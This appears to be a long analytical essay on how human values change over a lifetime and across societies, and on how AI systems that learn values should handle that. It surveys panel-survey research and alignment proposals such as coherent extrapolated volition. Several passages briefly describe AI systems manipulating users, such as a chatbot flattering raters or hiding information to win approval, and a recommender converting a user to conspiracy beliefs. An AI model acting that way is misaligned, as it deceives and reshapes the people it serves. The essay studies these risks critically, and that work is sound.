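| Myopic reward | The person now judges the next step only | Left alone | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of values judges every step | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and pursuing those values can still change the person |
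| ParetoUD | No reachable self may do worse than under inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive answer. Bob ends up a believer, so he scores even the first video at 100, and a system that plans only one step ahead already gains by converting him. The idea is reasonable because people often understand their choices better in hindsight, but hindsight is less reliable if the system has shaped the person looking back. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering the rater or hiding information. This counts as a change in θ under their definition, although persuading a rater to prefer one answer is very different from changing her values.

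ParetoUD, their own proposal, takes the opposite approach. It first requires a policy to meet a condition they call unambiguous desirability, which means the policy must score at least as well as doing nothing for every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, or at least not mind.

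The condition gives a veto to every self a person could become. Suppose a tutoring system could teach Bob to check his sources. If the same system could also have made him a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob has a veto too, and he may regard the lessons as propaganda. More powerful systems can bring about more cognitive states, so they face more vetoes and may have no acceptable option except inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its builders should ask whether to build it at all.

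"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant that someone already uses every day. If Alice has relied on it for years, having it suddenly stop responding would change her life too.

Each objective fails in at least one example, but the examples don't show how often it would fail in practice. They are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues present them only as proof that the failures can occur. The examples also assume that the system knows the person's reward functions and how they change. No real system does, but this assumption strengthens the argument, because even a system with perfect knowledge would have to choose between the person's selves. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

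### What people would want after reflection

The right target may not be any of Alice's actual wishes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

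Yudkowsky applies this to character as well as facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In truth he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and wants to become a person who doesn't hate. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes it from Fred's volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed it as the initial goal of a very powerful AI, which would use it to work out what humanity wanted built next. He worried that programmers would otherwise build their own moral opinions into a machine permanently. He points out that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and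 that our descendants may be just as appalled by something we now consider normal. A system that served our present values would defend that practice, but one that anticipated our moral growth might help us end it.

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same values. Two people might read the same books and grow further apart, and the same person might reach different conclusions after hearing the arguments in a different order. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty, imagining Fred as a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify a safe AI's code. Different versions of Fred would probably specify different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these later selves. Yudkowsky also allows that different reasonable definitions of volition could each lead to their own stable result. In that case, the programmers would still determine the outcome by choosing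 a definition.

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" names three problems with predicting what a person would come to want. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is inconsistency, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

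He also wanted the system to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. For example, if our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. Later in the same essay he demoted these rules, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt.

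Failing safely is a good reply to the worry about convergence, but it works only if the system detects the problem. A system that extrapolates Fred along only one path will find no spread, because it has not examined the others.

A modest version avoids much of this. Yudkowsky says that a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly recommend aiming, where possible, at informed preferences, which are those people have after reflection. For Alice, this could mean reminding her why she made the original request, telling her about any new test results, and then ordering the food if she still wants it. This respects her present wishes and corrects only mistakes she would recognise herself. It would not help Bob once he was a believer, because he would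 reject the correction.

### Protecting the way values change

Ammann's answer starts from three claims: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change, and she calls the task of ensuring this the value change problem.

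Legitimacy here depends on how a change happens. Judging the result doesn't work well, because it will tend to look bad by the old values and good by the new ones. Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann thinks the main difference is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it at any time.

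This gives a reason to protect Bob without having to prove that conspiracy theories are bad for him. It also explains what is wrong with lock-in, which can prevent legitimate change. Ammann's concern extends beyond reward functions. Once a school measures success by grades, teachers and pupils may stop noticing curiosity, which grades do not capture. An AI system that screens job applications would apply a firm's existing criteria more strictly than a recruiter would, so the recruiter would lose the chance to meet an unusual candidate and realise that the criteria were wrong.

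The main objection is that nobody has a settled account of which processes are legitimate. Ammann presents her own account as a starting point and concedes that some cases are mixed. In one such case, Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender system repeatedly suggested jazz videos. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money, and such systems can exploit compulsive habits.

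If legitimacy required deliberate effort like Daniel's, it would also exclude much normal adult development and most childhood development. The new nurse on Bardi and Goodwin's automatic route, for example, never decides to change. The ability to change course is a better standard for the nurse, who can take another job, but it works less well for children because they can't choose other parents.

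A ban on illegitimate change could also rule out good outcomes. Ammann's view implies that one shouldn't press a button that would instantly make everyone opposed to war, with no chance to reconsider. She accepts this drawback because she fears that allowing such buttons would lead to worse results. Her defenders can add that society prohibits fraud and coercion without a complete theory of fair persuasion, so designers could start with the clear cases. But a system that acts on millions of people will mostly encounter cases like Finley's.

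Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that when a person's preferences conflict over time, the system should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant would probably not hide Alice's test results to keep her cheerful, even if she ended up more satisfied. Engineers could specify these standards without first deciding which Alice is the real one. But the standards can change too. A Victorian servant and a modern carer would treat an employer's bad habits differently. The proposal therefore moves part of the problem from one person's values to a society's norms.

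They also suggest a way to weaken the incentive to steer people. An assistant that cares about its total reward across many instructions has a reason to talk its user into giving easy ones. Their proposed system ranks courses of events only when the instructions and their timing are the same, and has no preference between courses in which these differ. It would do each task well and have no reason to influence which task comes next. One could try the same with values, by giving the system no preference between a future in which Bob becomes a believer and one in which he doesn't. But such a system would also have no reason to avoid converting him by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such preferences at scale.

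In a 2026 workshop paper, Kanwal and Tran try to protect good change with constraints that a system could follow. They extend the DR-MDP to track a person's beliefs separately from preferences, so the model can represent Marta's reaction to the burglars as a response to new information. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system then maximises its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change that person.

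One limit is on conflict between the layers. At each step the system measures how much the layers differ in the actions they recommend, and the total over time must stay below a set tolerance. For example, a system that helped a father earn more for his family should notice if longer hours were keeping him away from them. Another limit is on regret. Judging by their preferences at the end, the person must not disapprove too strongly of what happened.

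Neither limit would protect Bob. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants, goals and values may agree perfectly, and he will be glad the system converted him. Judging regret by a person's final preferences has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to stay within bounds that guard against manipulation and to keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence. These requirements would have to provide most of the protection in cases like Bob's. Someone would also have to set the tolerances.

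Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as too conservative to be useful, and they may well be right. But their explanation, that inaction always passes because it leaves the reward function unchanged, is slightly off. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people's values can change even when the system does nothing. Inaction passes because the test compares each policy with inaction. If some policy is better than inaction for some selves and worse for none, ParetoUD requires such a policy. The disagreement is mainly about how often such policies exist, which neither paper measures.

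### What would have to be true

Each answer rests on a claim about people that researchers could, at least in principle, check.

A system can serve a fixed core only if people have values that barely change over decades and are specific enough to guide a choice between real options. A value such as "wanting a good life" might never change in anyone, but it would not help the assistant decide about Alice's dinner. Values about change would have to be more stable than the values they govern, but none of the panel studies of values described so far measured them.

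Following people's current values is safe if those values drift slowly compared with how often engineers update the system, or if the drift is benign. The slow average change that Lersch found would be easy to keep up with. But that rate mostly describes ordinary life, without a system that gains from changing people, and values may change faster when such a system is present.

Extrapolation works only if reflection brings people closer together, or at least leads the same person to similar conclusions by different routes. Experiments on deliberation can test this on a small scale. If the order of the arguments largely determined people's conclusions, a system would have no single answer to predict.

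To protect the process by which values change, an AI system needs an observable difference between good and bad ways of changing. A person's satisfaction doesn't distinguish them, since Bob and Elsa are both satisfied. Researchers could show people accounts of how someone's values changed, with the old and new values removed, and see whether they agree on which changes were acceptable. If people agreed only when they could see the new values, their judgments would mostly reflect whether they liked those values. Even if they agreed without seeing them, an AI system would still have to recognise the difference from the records it has during the change, while there is still time to stop.

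## How much lasting change adults undergo

Researchers who think values settle early and those who think values keep changing mostly agree on what the panel studies show. Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion was the opposite of Lersch's, but both studies found small, lasting changes on most items.

Both sides tested, for each item, whether a model with lasting change fits better than one without it. Such a test can detect a trivial change if the sample is large enough, and it can miss a substantial one if there are few respondents or only two answer options. The number of items that favor each model therefore doesn't show how much people change.

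Edelmann and colleagues, a team that includes Kiley and Vaisey, instead measured the amount of lasting change. They combined the data both sides had used, for a total of 609 items from seven panels in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They first released the paper as a preprint in October 2023. In a revised version, they covered 610 items and paid more attention to change that doesn't follow a straight line. In both versions, they conclude that lasting change is common but explains little of the variation in people's answers.

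### Splitting up the variation in people's answers

Edelmann and colleagues fit a straight line to each person's answers over time, as Lersch did. They then divide the variance of all the answers (their average squared distance from the mean) into three parts.

| Part | How they calculate it | Typical share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences, V(D) | what the model explains if each person stays at the midpoint of their own line | 55 to 70 percent |
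| Lasting change, V(C) | what the model explains in addition when each person moves along their line | 3 to 8 percent |
| Fluctuation | whatever is left, including measurement error | 22 to 37 percent |

Their main measure, omega (ω), leaves out fluctuation:

ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D)).

If lasting change accounts for 6 percent of the variance and stable differences for 60 percent, omega is 0.06 / 0.66, or about 0.09. The median omega across the 609 items was 0.094. Half of the items fell between 0.053 and 0.139, and the highest was 0.26.

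Unlike φ, the weight that Kiley and Vaisey estimated, omega also reflects changes that everyone shares, because each person's line includes the average trend.

### Which answers change most

About 6 percent of the items had an omega above 0.20. Many of these were about things that had themselves changed, such as the government of the day or the respondent's finances. Confidence in the executive branch, for example, had an omega of 0.24 in the General Social Survey. Omega tended to be very low for religious identification, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties.

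The figures for single items deserve some caution. Edelmann and colleagues list social trust and abortion among the subjects with essentially no lasting change, but in their table, omega for similar trust questions is 0.00 in the General Social Survey, 0.12 in a British panel and 0.13 in another American one. For the separate abortion questions, it ranges from 0.03 to 0.14.

Most of the items measure attitudes, but some of those closest to values come from the British Household Panel Survey, which asked people how important eight things were to them. Omega was 0.10 for having children, 0.16 for being independent, 0.19 for money and 0.20 for good friends. All eight were above the study's median, and they averaged about 0.16. This counts against the idea that broad values must be steadier than opinions about policies. Still, two of the eight are owning a home and having a good job, which might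 matter less to people once they have paid off a mortgage or retired. In the Australian panel, the importance of religion had an omega of only 0.05.

Omega also differs by education. For more than 80 percent of the items in the General Social Survey, lasting change made up a larger share among people without a college degree than among graduates. Most differences were below two percentage points, but on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, omega was almost four times as high among those without a degree. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may make people's political outlook more fixed, but note that graduates also differ from non-graduates in age, class and other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that college is the cause. Noise may also contribute, since earlier research found that graduates answer more consistently, and noisy answers can make a trend appear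 where there is none.

### What a small omega can hide

When people change in a straight line, omega is small even if they move quite far, so an omega of 0.09 doesn't show that adults hardly change. Suppose a woman answers 3, 4 and 5 in three evenly spaced surveys. She has moved two points, but her average squared distance from her midpoint is only (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. For any straight-line change measured in three evenly spaced surveys, this average is one-sixth of the squared change from start to end. With many surveys, it approaches one-twelfth.

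Now suppose that, over three surveys, half of a population moves up by one point and the other half moves down by one point. If people's midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, then

ω = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1.3²) = 0.09.

Everyone has moved by a full point, and omega is still at about the median of the real items.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far people moved on a typical item. If V(C) is 6 percent, the typical change from start to end is about 0.60 standard deviations with three readings and 0.85 with many. These figures are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large changes. They are calculated from the shares the studies reported, and none of the studies published them.

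These estimates are probably too high, because a line through a few noisy answers will usually slope even if the person hasn't changed. The model limits this by pulling each person's slope towards the average. But in a simple version of the model, noise can still make V(C) up to about twice as large as it should be. Halving V(C) to 3 percent gives a typical change of 0.42 to 0.60 standard deviations.

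That is still far more than the average of 0.07 standard deviations per decade that Edelmann and colleagues take from Lersch. If everyone had moved by exactly that much in a ten-year panel, V(C) would be below 0.1 percent. A few people changing dramatically couldn't make up the difference, because about one person in seventy would have to move by five standard deviations, which is further than most answer scales allow. Most likely, many people move moderately in opposite directions, and their moves mostly cancel out in the average. A value learner that only updated the population average would miss these moves.

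Stable differences also include the results of any change that happened before the panel began. A man who became religious at 35 and joined a panel at 40 counts as a stable believer. Edelmann and colleagues say this, but they also conclude that, for items with almost no measured change, the differences seem to come mainly from childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. Omega can't establish that because it doesn't show when the differences arose.

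An extreme example shows why. Imagine that everyone has identical views at 18 and then drifts in their own direction at their own constant speed. All differences between adults would then come from changes in adulthood. A panel that followed people from 40 to 50 would see ten years of drift, while the differences at its midpoint would reflect 27 years of it:

ω = (10²/12) / (10²/12 + 27²) = 0.01.

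So omega could be close to zero even if childhood had no influence at all. In that case, 60-year-olds would differ from one another much more than 25-year-olds do, which researchers could check with ordinary surveys. The example is unrealistic, but it shows that the case for early formation needs evidence from before adulthood.

### Evidence that the change really is small

One pattern in the results supports the settled view. If people kept moving in straight lines, V(C) would grow with the square of the time observed, so a twelve-year panel would show nine times as much as a four-year panel. The General Social Survey followed people for only four years and had a median omega of 0.069. The highest median in any panel was 0.135, about twice that, and that panel had unusually young respondents for many of its questions. The comparison is crude because the panels used different questions, but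 two is far below nine. Much of the apparent change over four years must be noise or movement that later stops or reverses.

Edelmann and colleagues compared each item's omega with and without each person's last survey. Omega was usually higher when the last survey was included and the period was therefore longer, as one would expect if some of the change is real. But items observed for longer had lower omegas than other items. The researchers think this is because surveys tend to keep asking the kinds of questions on which people change least.

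Another way to deal with noise is to test a model's predictions on answers it hasn't seen, because a trend that only fits noise won't improve them. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, does this with attitudes from the British Household Panel. For several questions, allowing for systematic change did little to improve the predictions. This is stronger evidence than a small omega, but such a test can also miss real change that is irregular, such as an abrupt change after a divorce, which is hard to predict from a trend.

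*The malleability of cultural values* defends the opposite view, that people's values change substantially within their lifetimes, using both panels and repeated surveys of different people. The two sides may disagree partly because one asks why people differ and the other asks how far they move, so both could be right. If everyone moved in the same direction by a full standard deviation over a long panel, that would be a major change in society. But by the one-twelfth rule, it would add only about 8 percent to the variance, and people would differ from one another as much as before.

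### Little change does not reveal its cause

People may change little because they are no longer open to change, or because their jobs and families stay much the same. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, argues that we can't tell which explanation is right from the total amount of change, since both predict little change. He therefore looked at what happens when people's lives do change.

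He used four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences. The six events were marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in people's answers after an event with the change in other people's answers over the same period.

Keskintürk found no substantive effect of any of these events, and the result didn't depend much on people's age at the event or their interest in politics. This counts against the idea that adults' political views stay stable because their roles do. But political opinions may be a poor measure of values. A new father might care more about security at home without changing his mind about immigration.

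### Separating change from noise

To measure how much people change, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021) repeated Kiley and Vaisey's test in Germany with only two to three months between surveys. About 400 people answered 47 items three times, and only four items showed lasting change, compared with 108 of 183 items in the American panels, which covered four years. Some of that difference probably reflects real change over the longer period, but the American samples were also much larger, which made smaller changes detectable.

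Noise can reverse a conclusion about which beliefs are most stable. In Edelmann and colleagues' table, fluctuation accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in whether British people support the Conservatives or Labour, but 28 to 40 percent of the variance in answers to single questions about matters such as public ownership and trade unions, so party loyalty looks much more stable. Evans and Neundorf, in *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, used the same British panel from 1991 to 2007 but combined several questions into one measure of values about equality and free enterprise, and found that these values were more stable than party loyalty.

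Dividing the Dutch panel's twelve-year correlation by its one-year correlation, to correct for noise, gave 0.83 for values. That sounds like near-perfect stability, but it leaves room for a typical relative change of

√(2 × (1 − 0.83)) = 0.58 standard deviations.

If the changes follow a bell curve, about two people in five moved by more than half a standard deviation relative to everyone else. A person who started in the middle and moved up by the typical amount would reach about the 72nd percentile. This is close to the range V(C) implied for attitudes, though both figures depend on rough corrections for noise.

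The correction works only if both correlations come from the same questionnaire and similar people. The six-week correlation of 0.75 for values, mentioned earlier, can't be used to correct every study. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 over four years in young adults. Dividing that by 0.75 gives 1.03, but a true correlation can't exceed 1.

### Asking people how much they have changed

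Asking people how their values have changed, or having an AI system ask its users, would be much cheaper. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30.

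This gap could come from memory, since the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. In that case, the 30-year-olds' predictions might be about right. Quoidbach and his co-authors checked the reports on personality against panel data, but they had no such check for values. Even a panel comparison can mislead, because noise can make a person's two answers differ when the person hasn't changed.

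Another objection is that people's predicted ratings can understate how much they expect to change. Suppose a man rates tradition at 4 and expects that rating to change by a point, but has no idea in which direction. His best guess for his future rating is still 4, which looks like a prediction of no change. Asking him directly how much he expects to change would avoid this problem.

People can also underestimate their past changes. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) studied Americans who had given their political opinions in 1973 and were asked in 1982 to recall them. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to what they had said in 1973. People who had changed their minds tended to believe they had always held their current views.

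These errors can be in opposite directions, so researchers can't simply add a fixed correction to people's own accounts. Such accounts can't replace records made at the time, but they are still useful for finding out why someone changed, which survey scores don't show.

### A panel that could measure lifetime change

Edelmann and colleagues call for more panels of young people and for surveying each person more times, since most of the questions they studied were repeated in only three to six surveys. To measure how much values change over a lifetime, researchers could recruit 12-year-olds in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and follow each group until at least age 60. If 3 percent left every year, each group would need roughly 4,300 children to have 1,000 adults remaining after 48 years. The researchers should try to trace people who leave, because those whose lives have changed most may be the hardest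 to keep.

The most informative result would be the correlation between people's values at 18 and at 60, corrected for noise. Its square is the share of the variation in people's values at 60 that researchers could have predicted from their values at 18. A correlation of 0.9 would make that share 81 percent, which would strongly support the view that values settle early. A correlation of 0.5 would make it 25 percent, meaning most of the differences developed during adulthood. Omega can't provide this correlation because it doesn't separate differences that date from childhood from those that developed later but before the panel began.

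To measure noise, the researchers should repeat the questions within two weeks during each round, and again after a few months. Vaisey has described an analysis of a panel with up to 17 surveys, in which a change counts as real only if a person crosses the midpoint of a scale and never crosses back. Anyone who crosses more than once is classed as vacillating. This rule is easy to apply, but a person who crosses in the last survey has had no chance to cross back. The rule also misses a move from weak to strong agreement. Recording the size and duration of each change would be better.

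With three birth cohorts, researchers could compare people of the same age in different decades, but they couldn't fully separate the linear effects of age, period and cohort on average scores. This matters less for the correlation between scores at 18 and 60, which doesn't change if all scores in a cohort rise by the same amount.

The researchers would need to test the questions for measurement invariance across ages, since "success" may mean exam results at 15 and a secure pension at 55. When they replace a question, they should ask the old and new versions together for several rounds.

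Studies of value change should also record behaviour, such as donations, volunteering and time spent with family. If a woman's ratings of benevolence rise for ten years while she helps others no more than before, she may only be using the scale differently. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure, because people give less when they lose their jobs, even if their values stay the same. Giving participants small choices with real stakes, such as how to divide a fixed payment between themselves and a charity, would make their behaviour easier to compare over time.

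The full result for the first group would take until 2078. Researchers could get a partial answer within about twenty years by also recruiting people aged 25, 40 and 55 at the start, so that the groups together covered most of adult life. These groups would show how much adults change at each age, but researchers would still need the children's panels to learn how much of an adult's outlook was already there at 18.

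## Whether the values of whole societies move in a predictable direction

Cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, can shift a country's average values even if no adult's values change. If economic development pushes values in a known direction, engineers who build a value learner for a whole country could plan for the shift. If the direction depends on history and luck, they can only keep asking people what they value.

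### Why prosperity might give change a direction

Modernisation theory holds that economic development changes people's values in roughly the same way everywhere. Ronald Inglehart, who devised the questions on materialism, based his version on two hypotheses, summarised in *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*. The scarcity hypothesis is that people who are short of food or safety put those first, and people who have enough of both turn to other goals, such as autonomy. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in, so prosperity changes values after a delay. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, puts most weight on whether people grew up worrying about survival or taking it for granted.

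A country's average values could keep changing for decades after its economic growth ends. Suppose a poor country becomes rich around 1980 and then stops growing. In 2000, only adults under about 40 have grown up secure, and in 2020 only those under about 60. This delay makes the theory hard to refute quickly, because its defenders can reply that the secure generation is still too young.

Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, measures the result with an index of emancipative values. *Why the Future Is Democratic* (Welzel, 2021) builds the index from twelve survey questions on four subjects: equality between women and men, whether children should learn independence or obedience, how much say people should have in public affairs, and tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Scores run from 0 (purely authoritarian) to 1 (purely emancipative). Many of the questions are about attitudes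 to particular things, and the value is what the answers have in common.

Welzel argues that through education and rising living standards, people learn to plan their own lives and then no longer want to be told what to think. He expects values to change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, in every region but at different speeds. He allows for temporary swings in public mood, and he thinks rulers who promote nationalism or religion can slow the spread of emancipative values but not stop it.

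### What the cultural map shows

Inglehart and Welzel also placed countries on a map with two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the vertical axis as running from traditional to secular values, depending on how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, depending on how freely people plan their lives without regard to family obligations. The survey's organisers report that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable since the early 1980s, and that populations move towards the secular, self-expressive corner as they become richer and better educated.

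Countries' stable positions suggest that history matters, and their movement towards one corner suggests that development matters too. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, estimated how much of the difference between countries history and development each explain. Their "cultural zones" are groups of countries with a shared religious or colonial past, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America.

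| Axis | Economy alone | Cultural zone alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Survival to self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

Adding a country's cultural zone to a model that already includes its economy explains only 3 percentage points more of the variation on the self-expression axis, but 43 more on the traditional axis. Protestant countries tend to be rich, though, so much of the explained variation could be due to either cultural zone or the economy, and Inglehart and Welzel concede that their data can't separate the two.

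The bigger limitation is that the table compares different countries at about the same time. If each country had kept its 1900 values and the self-expressive countries had since become rich, the table could look the same, even though growth had changed nobody's values.

### Values that could have gone another way

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill (2022) argues that moral change is often contingent, meaning that it depends on events that could easily have gone differently. His main example is the abolition of slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while it was still profitable, after a long campaign in which a small number of Quakers played a large part. MacAskill thinks slavery could plausibly have survived in industrial societies if people like them had not organised against it.

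Nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, partly because countries influenced one another. Britain used treaties and its navy to press others to give up the slave trade, and reformers abroad copied British campaigners. A defender of modernisation theory can reply that such widespread abolition looks more like a common cause than luck. Abolition by twenty isolated societies would be strong evidence of a general tendency, but it is closer to a single case if nineteen of them were following the twentieth.

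The economist Robin Hanson is more worried about drift. Cultures whose values made them weak or led them to have few children used to shrink, or else they copied more successful neighbours. He calls this process cultural selection, and argues that it has become so weak that values can now drift uncorrected.

Random drift can look like progress for a long time. If support for an idea rises or falls by one point at random each year, after forty years it will typically be about six points from where it started (√40 is 6.3). Anyone looking back would see a trend and could probably think of a reason for it. A trend in a single country, or in a group of countries that imitate one another, is therefore weak evidence of a lasting direction.

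### Forty years of growing apart

If development leads to the same values everywhere, we might expect countries to become more alike as the world gets richer. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Each round had new respondents, so the data show how countries changed, not how individuals did.

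They chose 40 questions that the survey had asked in all seven rounds and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. For each question, they calculated the average answer in each country and the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how widely countries are spread. If the spread grows from one round to the next, values are diverging. As a second measure, they calculated how far each country's average was from the median country's, and averaged that distance over the 40 questions.

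Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first round to the last, the spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. The questions on divorce, suicide and abortion also had some of the largest increases in spread. Countries tended to diverge faster on questions more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). How fast they diverged was not clearly related to how religious or secular the question was.

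The large percentages may overstate the divergence, because few countries took part at the beginning. One of Jackson and Medvedev's comparisons includes 11 countries from the first round and 52 from the last, so some of the extra spread could come from new kinds of countries joining. When they looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, the average distance from the world's middle country still rose, but only by about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, and all of the rise came before the 2010s. The divergence seems real, but large on only a few moral questions and small on most others.

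Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, as modernisation theory would predict. Richer countries' values were also further from the world's middle, but this held in Europe and not clearly in Asia or Africa. The association between the geographic distance between two countries and the difference in their values roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.35, so neighbours became more alike while regions moved apart.

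In *World Value Drift*, Hanson considers it mildly good news that the rest of the world has not followed the rich West's large changes in values. He still thinks there is too little diversity, and he suspects that elites elsewhere are closer to the Western trend and that other people will eventually follow them. If he is right, today's divergence could be temporary.

### The same road at different speeds

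Welzel's theory doesn't require countries to become more alike in any given decade. Two countries could follow exactly the same path towards accepting divorce but grow less alike for a time because one started twenty years after the other.

| Year | Accept divorce in A | Accept divorce in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 40 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
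| 60 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 80 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

Researchers who stopped in year 40 would correctly report that the gap had grown eightfold, but they would be wrong to conclude that the countries were heading for different destinations. The reply is therefore right that growing spread alone can't refute modernisation theory. The important question is whether the country that is behind is moving too.

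The values of whole societies sometimes move in a predictable direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places moved in the same direction, though the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. But the share of people who thought children should learn obedience rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan, while it fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia. On the seven questions with the most divergence, averages in Asia and Africa stayed roughly level. A country whose values have stayed level for forty years may later change in the same direction as others, or it may never do so.

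*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a reply to Welzel, reports his index for 29 countries that Freedom House did not rate as politically free in 1995. The average score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 between each country's earliest survey since 1990 and its latest. Colombia's score rose by 0.14, while those of Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each fell by 0.09. Scores rose in 19 countries and fell in 8, which gives Welzel some support, but 17 of the 29 moved by no more than 0.03. China's score fell from 0.41 to 0.39 during one of the fastest economic expansions in history.

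A defender could answer that most Chinese adults still grew up poor. Russia and Turkey are harder to explain by delay alone, and Welzel has helped develop another explanation. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found that formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western Europe's values, while the gap between the Union and its eastern neighbours grew. They argue that rulers outside the Union increasingly defined their nations against the West and treated emancipative values as foreign. They therefore expected those values to weaken in Russia and Turkey, even though output per person had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. In the critics' figures, neither country moved much. Russia went from 0.38 to 0.40 and Turkey from 0.38 to 0.36.

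If this explanation is right, prosperity still matters, but a government's choice of allies can determine whether it changes people's values. Forecasters would then need to predict politics as well as the economy.

Welzel's charts show a steadier rise than the surveys because he reconstructs earlier values from later answers. He treats differences between older and younger people as traces of past change, and projects each generation's answers back to its youth. The critics object that this assumes ageing has no effect on people's values. They add that his method raises each country's estimate a little for every passing year, so the result has to show a rise. Some of the estimates are certainly odd, such as those in which Germans become more emancipative in the 1930s and people in Saudi Arabia today hold more liberal views than Swedes did between the wars.

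Welzel argues in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that a global generational shift is under way. Differences between generations are a reason to expect change, because young people who differ from their grandparents may well stay different as they age. But repeated surveys are better evidence of how a society has changed, and outside the established democracies they show much less change than Welzel infers from generational differences.

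### Marks that last for centuries

Economic historians have tried to show that old events still shape values. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether farming with a plough, which takes upper-body strength, gave men the field work and kept women at home. They combined anthropologists' records of more than 1,200 ethnic groups with data on where the groups' descendants live now. In countries where everyone descends from plough users, women's labour force participation was about 15 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar countries where nobody does. People there were also more likely to say that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, which is one of Welzel's twelve questions.

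Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and his co-authors compared land suited to crops that reward ploughing, such as wheat, with land suited to crops that don't, such as millet. They also studied the children of immigrants, who grow up under the same laws as their neighbours, and found a similar pattern.

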